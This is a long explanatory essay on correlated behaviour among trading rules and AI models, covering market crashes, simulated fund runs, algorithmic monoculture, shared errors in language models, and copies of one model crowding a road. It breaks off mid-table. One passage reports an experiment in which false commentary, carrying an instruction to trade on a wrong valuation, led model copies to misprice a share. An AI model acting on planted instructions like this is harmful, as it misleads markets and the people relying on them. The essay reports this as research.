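Under one version of the rule, a fund holds shares worth three times its margin above the floor. A fund with $100 million and a floor of $80 million has a margin of $20 million, so it holds $60 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, its holding is worth $54 million and the portfolio $94 million. The margin has shrunk to $14 million, so the rule allows only $42 million in shares, and the fund has to sell $12 million. A single fund can do this easily, but when many sell at once, each fund's sales push share prices down and shrink the others' margins.

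The presidential task force that investigated the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, reported in 1988 that such rules covered $60–90 billion of shares. Prices had fallen about 10% between Wednesday and Friday of the previous week. By then, the rules required the funds to sell at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion, so they began Monday with a large backlog. Other institutions knew this and sold ahead of them. A grid operator can use a known schedule to meet a surge in demand, but traders who know that others are about to sell have a reason to sell first.

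The task force's figures imply sales of about $1.2 billion for each 1% fall. If every $1 billion sold had lowered prices by 0.4%, a figure chosen for illustration, k would have been 0.48 and the first shock would have almost doubled. If the same rules had governed $90 billion instead of $60 billion, k would have been 0.72 and the multiplier 3.6.

Of the three crashes, 1987 most closely resembles a fleet of identical controllers. The funds followed nearly the same formula and reacted to the same index, and the formula took no account of how many others were using it. But the formula cannot explain the whole fall. In 1988, the economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that 19 had fallen by more than 20% in October 1987, including many where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance.

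### August 2007

Quantitative long/short funds, which use statistical models to pick shares, suffered the losses of August 2007, which barely showed in the main share indices. These funds buy the shares their models favor and sell short the ones they expect to do badly, which means borrowing shares, selling them and having to buy them back later. Gains and losses from movements of the whole market largely cancel.

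In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) tried to reconstruct the episode from hedge-fund returns and a simulated strategy. Every day, the strategy bought shares that had recently done worse than average and sold short those that had done better. It lost almost 7% between 7 and 9 August and regained about 6% on 10 August. The quick recovery suggests that the losses came from sales that pushed prices away from what investors thought the shares were worth, rather than from bad news about the companies.

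They hypothesize that one or more large portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral from a firm with losses elsewhere. Closing a long/short portfolio means selling the favored shares and buying back the ones sold short, so any fund with a similar portfolio loses on both sides at once.

Borrowing turned those losses into more sales. If a fund's positions are worth eight times its capital, a 2% loss on those positions costs it 16% of its capital. To return to a ratio of eight, it has to close 16% of its positions, which causes similar losses at the next fund. A fund that closed positions this way on 9 August also missed much of the next day's recovery.

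In a follow-up study, Khandani and Lo (2011) place the start earlier. They attribute the losses to funds reducing their positions throughout July and the first week of August, combined with a temporary withdrawal of capital from 8 August by market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at posted prices. In the formula, the funds' common response produced the sales, and the market makers' withdrawal increased the effect of each sale on prices. The simulations suggest a brief unwinding between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August.

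The episode is consistent with similar rules acting together, although the funds mainly shared holdings. Their models had led them to similar portfolios during quiet months, much as a long period of high electricity prices drains every home battery, and the first forced sale then put them all under the same pressure. The evidence is indirect because hedge funds keep their positions secret, and Khandani and Lo call their account a set of conjectures.

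### 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 fits this pattern less well. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) attributes it to the collective behavior of homogeneous algorithms with similar strategies. The investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) found a more mixed group of programs.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already falling, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, which also use automated programs, bought many of the contracts at first. They keep their positions small and hold them for seconds or minutes, so they soon wanted to sell.

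The high-frequency traders sold largely to one another. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The sell program set its pace by trading volume, so this trading made it sell faster even though few new investors were buying. For example, if trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program that aims for 9% of volume increases its sales from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500. The two different rules formed a feedback loop that neither would have produced alone. At 2:45:28, the exchange's safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

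Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. High-frequency traders kept the same trading pattern when prices collapsed, rather than all switching to selling at some threshold. As usual, they avoided holding large positions, which that afternoon left the sell program with too few buyers who would keep what they bought.

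Similar rules did act together in a later part of the crash. Many firms that normally post prices for individual shares run systems that pause their trading when prices move beyond preset limits, so that a person can check the data. Many of these systems stopped within minutes of one another, like the inverters in the Blue Cut fire. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed buyers that all the firms relied on. Some shares then had almost no buy orders left except placeholders at absurd prices, and a few traded for a cent.

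Meng and Chen also estimate that a 3.5% underlying shock was amplified into a 5.7% fall, a multiplier of 1.63, which corresponds to a k of about 0.39. But most of the fall reversed within the hour, so the lasting bad news from those minutes was probably much smaller than 3.5%. Elsewhere in the paper, their model gives a multiplier of about 1.3.

### A run on a simulated fund

These crashes involved rules that people had written. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik, Leonello and Panetti tested investors that learn or reason for themselves. In their setup, 50 investors each own a share of a mutual fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem it now for 1 unit of money or stay until the fund's investments mature. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and those who stay bear that loss.

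The fund's investments have a strength between 0 and 1. At a strength of 0.6, an investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody redeems but only about 0.79 if the other 29 investors do. Redeeming is always better below 0.5, and staying is always better above about 0.77. Between those values, each investor's best choice depends on what the others do, so a run can start because investors expect one.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each investor estimated what staying and redeeming would earn at each strength, usually chose the action with the higher estimate, and sometimes tried the other at random. After every round, it moved its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way toward the payoff it received. The random trials became rarer over the 500,000 rounds. By the end, all of these investors redeemed when the strength was below about 0.56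 and stayed invested when it was higher.

The researchers then added default risk. Strength became the probability that the fund paid out in full, and if it didn't, investors who had stayed received nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, so an investor who cared only about averages would have behaved as before. But the Q-learning investors now redeemed together even at strengths above 0.77, where staying was better whatever the others did. They switched from full to zero redemption at around 0.85.

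The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect. At a strength of 0.8, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems. Each default cuts an investor's estimate of that value by a tenth, so five defaults in a row would lower it from 1.6 to about 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1. Such a streak is rare, but it has thousands of chances to occur during training. Once the investor prefers redeeming, it rarely tries staying again, so it rarely learns that its estimate is too low. Its exit also lowers the payoff for those who remain, which lowers their estimates too.

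This bias shrank considerably when investors lost less in each default. When investors recovered 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, the switch came about 20 percentage points lower. A slower learning rate only delayed the drift toward redeeming.

The other group was 30 separate runs of one language model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. They redeemed together when the fund was weak and stayed together when it was strong, and default risk hardly affected them because they calculated the average payoff. In the middle range, some stayed and some redeemed. According to their written reasoning, they split because they made different assumptions about the others. Some expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everyone, some expected them to play safe, and some assumed they were equally likely to do either. Tiny numerical differences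 between runs were enough to make identical copies reason differently.

They agreed much better when each investor received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the fund's strength. All 30 then reasoned that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff. At a true strength of 0.55, with readings up to 0.05 too high or too low, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed. The theoretical cutoff for these settings is about 0.57, so all 30 should redeem at any strength below 0.52 and stay at any strength above 0.62. The copies all used the same rule, so their actions differed only because of the errors in their readings.

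Anand and colleagues conclude that supervisors need to know which kinds of AI investors use. The experiment supports that for these two designs, but it provides little evidence about language models in general. It tested one model, in a game that each copy played once, and rewording the task in abstract terms noticeably reduced redemptions in the middle range. It also did not include a market in which the two kinds of investor trade with each other.

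### Trading views across different language models

Investors who use different models might be expected to disagree more than copies of one model. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models how much they would buy or sell in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. The team included Lo, who had studied the 2007 losses.

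The researchers calculated how strongly each model's trades responded to the gap between price and value, subtracted that response, and measured how closely the remainders moved together in each pair of models. The correlation was higher in pairs with higher average general ability, measured either by an exam or by users' votes on answers. Whether the same company had made both models had no significant effect. Using models from several providers might therefore add less diversity than it seems to.

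Averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance only to 0.010, from 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so an investor who consulted many of them would have the equivalent of about two independent agents.

The trend with model ability warrants caution. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs, and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. Several of the models were small and cheap. A weak model that answers erratically will correlate poorly with every other model, so part of the trend may reflect fewer random errors rather than converging judgments. The remainders also include sensible reactions to the price trend or to analysts' views, and two good models ought to agree on those.

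Ross and colleagues also put language models into a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. Each simulation used copies of a single model. The share's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later dropped to 90. As copies replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely, because the copies bought when the share was cheap and sold when it was expensive. Correlated trading helped in this case because it formed a self-correcting loop, like that of electricity prices.

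The benefit disappeared when every copy received false commentary in each round stating that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. With only copies trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas it had always done so with neutral commentary. Because the copies all acted on the same error in one market, their trades moved the price away from the true value. The test was severe because the commentary included an explicit instruction to trade on the lower estimate, and the copies had no other source to check it against. It does not show whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false commentary better.

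### Are real portfolios converging?

American investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. Researchers can compare two portfolios by cosine similarity, which is 0 if they have no shares in common and 1 if they hold the same shares in the same proportions. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses 99.5 million reported holdings from 2013 to 2024. It estimates from the trend toward more similar portfolios that about 70% of institutions use AI. The estimate assumes that AI drives this trend, so it cannot be used as evidence for that assumption.

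Their other paper reports that average similarity rose by 42% between 2013 and 2024, with rises of 58% among institutions that use AI and 19% among the rest. These figures come from a simulation they calibrated to the filings, not from the holdings themselves. Meng and Chen acknowledge that a simulation consistent with market data does not establish a cause. Over the same years, more money moved into index funds, and institutions adopted similar risk models. Either change would make portfolios more alike even without AI. Language models were not widely available for most of the period, so they could explain only the last part of any rise.

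Meng and Chen offer one test of their explanation. If AI investors share their errors, the spread of their returns should be about the same in calm and in stress, whereas forced sales by funds with different debts should widen it. The spread among AI investors was 1.08 times as large in stress as in calm, which is not a significant change, and among other investors it was 1.41 times as large. The result fits their explanation, but the data are quarterly and cover few crises, so a real change among the AI investors could have gone unnoticed.

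Studies of funds' returns have produced different results. *Quantitative fund homogenization and systemic risk in the stock market* (Li, Zheng and Ji) found marked similarity among 421 Chinese quantitative funds between 2015 and 2024. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* summarizes research in which the returns of AI-driven hedge funds moved together less than those of other funds. Both findings can be true, since quantitative funds need not use AI and early adopters of AI may have been looking for unusual strategies. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025) also found that AI was still a small part of European fund management. Only a small share of funds advertised their use of AI, and managers used language models mainly to support human decisions.

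Even a clear rise in portfolio similarity would not show how funds behave when prices fall. Two index funds can hold identical portfolios for decades without either selling in response to a bad day, so k could be low even in a market full of such funds. The filings also omit short positions, which were half of the problem in August 2007, and because they are quarterly, they cannot show a crash that lasts minutes.

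Counting which AI models firms use has a similar weakness, because only the models that trade affect the price. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) simulated markets of language-model agents and found that how a news event was presented greatly changed which model families traded on it. If five models were equally common and a headline led four of them to hold, every order would come from copies of the fifth.

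## Algorithmic monoculture and shared foundation models

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm or on closely related ones. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same variety. Critics of shared algorithms often worry that an algorithm that has worked for years will fail all its users at once when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without such a change, and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each user had before.

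### Two firms and one ranking

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates. Ana would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 3 and Carl 0, but the firms can't observe this, so they rely on rankings. Each firm has its own evaluator, who gets the order right 60% of the time and otherwise ranks Ben first, Carl second and Ana last. The two evaluators err independently. A vendor sells an algorithm that makes the same mistake only 20% of the time but gives every customer the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

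| Both firms use | Average value of first hire | Average value of second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own evaluators | 7.2 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| The shared algorithm | 8.6 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

The algorithm improves the first hire but worsens the second by more. When the shared ranking underrates Ana, the first firm hires Ben and the second, using the same list, hires Carl, so Ana is not hired 20% of the time. With separate evaluators, the second firm evaluates the remaining candidates itself, and Ana is not hired only if both evaluators underrate her, which happens 16% of the time.

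Each firm does better on average with the algorithm than with its own evaluator, whichever its competitor uses. If the competitor uses the algorithm, the firm gets 5.5 with the algorithm and 5.4 with its evaluator. If the competitor uses an evaluator, the firm gets 6.8 with the algorithm and 5.7 with its evaluator. Both firms therefore buy the algorithm and get 5.5 each, although they would get 5.7 each if neither did. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

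Their general proof also depends on the second hire. Suppose the algorithm and the evaluators are equally accurate, and the first firm has used the algorithm. If the second firm's fresh ranking puts the same person on top, that person has gone, and the firm takes the runner-up, who is as good on average as the algorithm's runner-up. If the fresh ranking has a different person on top, the firm gets a first choice instead of a second choice. The advantage of a fresh ranking is therefore

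(probability that the top choices differ) × (average value of the first choice minus that of the second, when they differ).

If this is positive, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator when the two are equally accurate. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between them. At that point, either choice gives the firm what it would get by using its evaluator against a competitor with a more accurate ranking. Under a second condition in the proof, this is less than it would get if both firms used evaluators, because a more accurate competitor leaves worse candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at the point of indifference, both firms adopt it and both do worse than if they had used evaluators.

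The loss can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with three candidates and normally distributed errors in which the loss from sharing the algorithm is about 4%, and a case with three firms in which each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Sharing makes no difference in one standard model, which fills each place on the list by a weighted lottery. An algorithm is worth sharing if it is accurate enough, which in the example means underrating Ana less than 16% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

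The harm in the example comes from a shared error, because a firm that passes over Ana loses 7 even if no other firm uses the algorithm. The firms compete for candidates but do not overload anything, so evidence from overloaded feeders does not directly support the result.

### How models become alike

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and reuse as the base of many applications. An applicant may therefore face the same model at several firms, even when those firms bought their software from different vendors. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues studied the hypothesis that systems with shared components produce more similar outcomes, so that they may all reject the same people.

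The base model is the most obvious shared component. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a text model from Meta's Llama family with a related model that also handles images. When both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping parts of the public internet. Tuning, which is further training to make a model helpful and polite, can narrow its output. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that generated book reviews were overwhelmingly positive and varied much less than human reviews. It suggests that tuning may worsen this lack of variety, and reports that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did little to help.

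Companies that copy one another's prompts make their applications even more alike. When a provider replaces a hosted model, the behavior of every application that uses it can change at about the same time.

The number of available models is a poor guide to the number in wide use. Kim and colleagues mention one leaderboard with more than 2,000 models, while Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, estimates that decision-makers consult about three to five major models. Even an equal split among five models might add little diversity. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.9 between two users of the same model and 0.6 between users of different models. If the five models have equal shares, two random users share a model 20% of the time, the average correlation is 0.66, and the effective number of independent advisers can't exceed about 1.5. If one model has half the users and the others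 have 20, 15, 10 and 5%, the limit is 1.4. In this example, the correlation between different models matters more than the concentration of use.

### How often different models fail together

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) tested whether commercial systems fail on the same cases. The study used records from 2020 to 2022 of services for speech recognition, facial emotion recognition and text sentiment analysis, with three competing services for each task. On one set of spoken digits, the services had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If they had failed independently, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. All eleven datasets had more joint failures than independent errors would produce.

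Improving individual services did little for the people whom every service failed. When a service improved, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed but only 10% of those it did fix. In one dataset, Amazon's service corrected 78 shared failures and created 78 new ones. The researchers also compared dermatology models with human specialists and found that the specialists' outcomes were even more alike than the models', so replacing an algorithm with several people does not guarantee diverse outcomes.

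Kim and colleagues extended this work to more than 350 language models. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because accurate models will often agree just by both being right. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four answer options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

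Models agreed more when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, expected agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buyers who independently pick the most accurate models from different providers may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

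These shared errors make language models less reliable at grading one another, because a grader that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. In tests by Kim and colleagues, graders systematically overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company.

The team also had 20 language models score résumés for real job descriptions. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and each interviewed its top quarter, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used language models chosen at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other three quarters would get none. Some of the rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuitable.

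The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Among the arrangements with language models, one shared model gave the firms the worst hires. Using the latest model from each company gave them the best, even though those models were more alike than a random selection, because accuracy mattered more than diversity. Applicants who were hired did better under a single shared model, because every firm wanted the applicants it rated highly, and those applicants could choose their favorite firm.

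### Similar models or hard questions?

Two unrelated models can fail together because some questions are hard for both. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time overall, with 100% accuracy on the easy half of the questions and 60% on the hard half, and that their errors on any given question are independent. If their errors were also independent across the whole set, both would be wrong 4% of the time. They are both wrong 8% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. Question difficulty moves both models' error rates together, much as a shared price affects two chargers.

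Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another kind or for a person. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) did correct for it in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzing both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and in some pairs it became slightly negative. Two of the three critics had helped establish the concern, Garg through the 2025 study and Raghavan through the original hiring model.

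This does not prove that the models are independent. The method infers difficulty from the same models' answers, so a blind spot they all share can look like a set of hard questions. The researchers demonstrated this with 40 closely related programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The programs appeared uncorrelated when analyzed alone, and their similarity became visible only after the researchers added other kinds of program, for which different cases were hard. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of question properties can explain any pattern of agreement without any dependence between the models.

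Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations in the case of Helm. On Hugging Face, the models formed two groups that matched the models' origins better than their skills, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture.

The right measure depends on its use. A hospital that uses a second model to check the first needs to know how often both will be wrong, which in the example is 8% of the time, whatever the cause. The corrected measure helps a buyer judge whether a different model of equal accuracy would reduce that figure, which is unlikely if the cases are hard for every model.

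### Shared forecasting errors

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The three models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number of independent agents, though Spiro's own figure is 1.3. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was still 0.78 without the suspicious cases.

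The figure is weaker evidence of similarity between the models than it seems, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. If two people chose unrelated forecasts at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions turned out "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Better evidence of a common error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

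Spiro then looked for signs that people had adopted these errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast from February 2023 onward. The community had moved toward the models' forecasts, but also toward the truth. After he accounted for the movement toward the truth, the remaining movement toward the models' forecasts was small and not statistically significant.

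The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Few people can have used ChatGPT for long by February 2023, and the forecasts in the comparison came from later models that were not yet available. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy them. The study therefore does not show whether less experienced people adopt such errors today.

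People may also have influenced the models, which could have learned these biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, the community's biases across five subject areas already had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases, but five subject areas are too few to establish that the models learned them from people.

### Similar code and different solutions

Even when a model gives everyone similar suggestions, users can change them. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the text of the code became more alike, but the variety of approaches to the problems did not measurably change.

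The convergence was strongest in routine parts of the code, such as variable names and the commands that load or plot data, and did not appear in the choice of machine-learning method. Burtch suggests that people tell an assistant which method they want and leave the details to it, so the details converge on the assistant's defaults. The clearest example is the random seed, a starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Many programmers already used 42, a reference to a Douglas Adams novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% in May 2026.

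The finding may not carry over to other work. Contestants win by outperforming everyone else, so they have a reason to look for an unusual approach. An office worker who wants an acceptable answer may leave the approach to the assistant as well. Contests with more signs of AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches by one of Burtch's two measures, though the link was about half as strong as for the text. His evidence is consistent with AI causing the change, but other changes over the same years could have contributed.

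### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. The best-known objection is that one shared algorithm could reject the same people everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, so if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Critics answer that people rejected by every screening program never receive human attention. Hedden and Raghavan think such attention is worth little if it does not change who gets a job.

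The arithmetic is correct for jobs, but it doesn't apply to the services that Toups and colleagues studied. If every speech recognizer fails to understand a speaker, no other speaker gains access as a result. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can grow when the number of places isn't fixed. A fixed total also doesn't determine who misses out, and they show that this question could favor either system, depending on assumptions about the algorithms' biases.

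They give more weight to the objection that separate algorithms, like the two evaluators in Ana's case, collectively hold more information. They respond by proposing to pool that information in one shared algorithm. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates led to the best hires. Separate rankings came a close second, and a shared ranking based on a single estimate came last.

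Hedden and Raghavan's simulations assume independent errors. Averaging ten firms' estimates then reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.16, but it would fall only to 0.37 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Pooling also requires someone to keep collecting the separate estimates, and firms might stop producing them once they can buy the shared ranking. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that pooling is always practical.

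Another objection is that a shared platform may stop showing a good candidate to anyone if the first recruiters ignore them, while separate platforms would each give the candidate another chance. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, in a simple model where users always take the option that looks best, one shared record is more likely than several separate ones to misidentify the better option in the long run. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection, but note that real platforms deliberately show some less certain options.

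They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit from information its rivals lack. They cite a result showing that firms free to choose their method get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. This guarantee rules out a collapse but still allows a far larger loss than the 4% in the hiring model.

### When shared models compete for the same thing

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists homogeneity among the risks of systems made up of many AI agents, because agents built on the same foundation model may fail together. Such agents can also cause harm when none of them is mistaken. If an assistant correctly tells 500 people that the same 60-seat restaurant is the best in town, most of them will not get a table. A more accurate assistant would make this crowding worse by sending even more people there.

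The comparison with device fleets directly supports only this kind of claim. The car timers that all started at 1 a.m. provide no evidence that two language models will misread the same medical scan or overlook the same applicant.

Hiring can involve crowding as well as shared errors. If every firm makes its first offer to the same few people, most of those offers fail and the firms have to search again. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as an exception to their argument about a fixed number of jobs. They also describe drug companies that use one algorithm to rank promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so each has a reason to look below the top of the list. But if they all gave the same model the same instruction to choose something less obvious, they could all end up with the second compound.

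Random choice would separate the chargers only if each drew its own number, as at the El Farol bar. The habit of setting the random seed to 42 is harmless in most Kaggle contests, but it could prevent this. If an assistant wrote a charger program that set the seed to 42 before drawing a random delay, every charger running it would wait the same amount of time and start together.

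## Experiments with copies of one language model sharing limited capacity

Prompting copies of one model to consider what others might do can make crowding worse, even though taking the others into account could in principle help them avoid it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads every day. When the researchers added one sentence about what the other drivers might do, the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

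### Two roads and four messages

If n of the N drivers choose a road, the journey on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. The journey takes about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 on a road with half the drivers, and 100 on a road with all of them.

Each driver was a separate call to the model. In the prompt, the researchers explained the rules, listed that driver's road and travel time for the last five days, and described how much the driver minded delays. They then asked the model to choose a road, taking into account how the others might react to the same information. The copies could not communicate. The researchers assigned roads at random on the first day and ran the 60-day game ten times for each of four daily broadcasts. They excluded the first five days from their results.

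If a share p of the drivers takes one road, the average journey is

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)².

An equal split gives an average of 60 minutes. If each driver tosses a coin, the share p has a variance of 1/(4N), so the expected average is 60 + 40/N minutes. For 50 drivers this is 60.8 minutes, so choosing at random, without using any information, adds less than a minute to the average.

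| Daily broadcast | Average journey | Drivers who change road each day | Drivers who take the previous day's emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | 66% | 69% |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 min | 71% | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | 7% | 4% |

Without a broadcast, the copies swung between the two roads, like the chargers that alternate between 2 and 3 a.m. On the second day of one run, 29 drivers took the slower road and 21 took the other. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 drivers on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone switched every morning. The drivers were all applying the same rule to similar experiences.

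With the warning, about 96% of the drivers used the same road day after day, although any of them could have gained by leaving. When 47 drivers are on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. A driver who switches alone becomes the fourth on the other road and takes 26.4 minutes. This outcome is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

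The crowding comes from an error the copies share. Each copy seems to expect the others to move to the emptier road, so it stays away and the road remains empty. The next day's broadcast names the same road and repeats the warning. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten warned runs to day 100, and none escaped this pattern. In one run, 89% of the reasons the copies gave mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding one, though such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

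### Bias and variation

Drivers can lose time by leaning toward the same choice every day or by varying too much from one day to the next. Let f be the share of drivers who take the previous day's emptier road. The formula for the average journey then becomes

average journey = 60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f].

The squared term gives the minutes added by bias, and the variance term gives the minutes added by variation. Without a broadcast, bias accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 minutes above 60. Bias also added about 34 minutes with the warning, but in the opposite direction, since almost everyone took the emptier road in one case and avoided it in the other. With yesterday's travel times, bias added about 6 minutes and variation about 5. With the tip alone, bias added almost nothing and variation added about 4 minutes.

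The copies were still far from independent under the tip. The variance of f was about 0.026, compared with about 0.005 for independent drivers. The formula for the effective number of independent agents therefore gives about nine for the 50 copies. It gives about 32 for the warned copies, because nearly all of them made the same choice every day and f varied little. An operator who looked only at this number would prefer the warned population, even though its journeys took half an hour longer.

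### Changing who hears what

The average journey was shortest when only some of the drivers were warned. Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to part of a group of 20 copies and yesterday's travel times to the rest. The average journey took 71 minutes with no copies warned, 65 with 5, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. About 70% of the copies that saw travel times took the emptier road, compared with 4% of the warned ones, so warning roughly 30% of the group should put about half of it on that road. The actual split was less even than this calculation predicts, probably because each group's behavior also changed when the two were mixed. Sending different messages to different agents is one possible remedy for synchronized fleets.

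In other runs, the researchers changed the broadcast on day 31. When they replaced the tip and warning with yesterday's travel times, 96–100% of the copies took the nearly empty road the next morning, crowding it instead. Journey times fell to 67–74 minutes in the following weeks. When they made the opposite change, no copies took the emptier road on the first day.

Adding travel times to the tip lengthened journeys from 64 to 80 minutes, because the copies began to switch back and forth between the roads. Adding them to the warning shortened journeys from 95 to 86 minutes. Even then, only 13% of the copies took the emptier road, although the broadcast showed that it had been much faster the day before.

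More information can also hurt much simpler agents. The researchers simulated drivers that keep an estimate of each road's travel time and choose the one with the lower estimate, with some randomness. These drivers averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast and 91 with a broadcast of yesterday's times, whereas the same broadcast cut the language model's average from 96 minutes to 71.

Journeys still averaged more than 90 minutes when the researchers gave the copies their full travel history, renamed the roads or strengthened the warning. They averaged 83 minutes with one milder version of the warning, which said that the road might not stay clear.

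### Temperature, reasoning and other models

Raising the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favors its most likely next word, does little to separate copies that strongly favor the same road. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 turns odds of 1,000 to 1 into about 126 to 1, so each copy still chooses that road about 99% of the time.

Ezaki and colleagues tested this and also turned on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering. They called a run frozen if the average split was 75:25 or more uneven, at most 20% of drivers switched roads each day, and the same road had the majority of drivers for at least ten consecutive days. The table gives means over five runs.

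| Model and setting | Tip alone | Tip and warning | Warned runs that froze |
|---|---|---|---|
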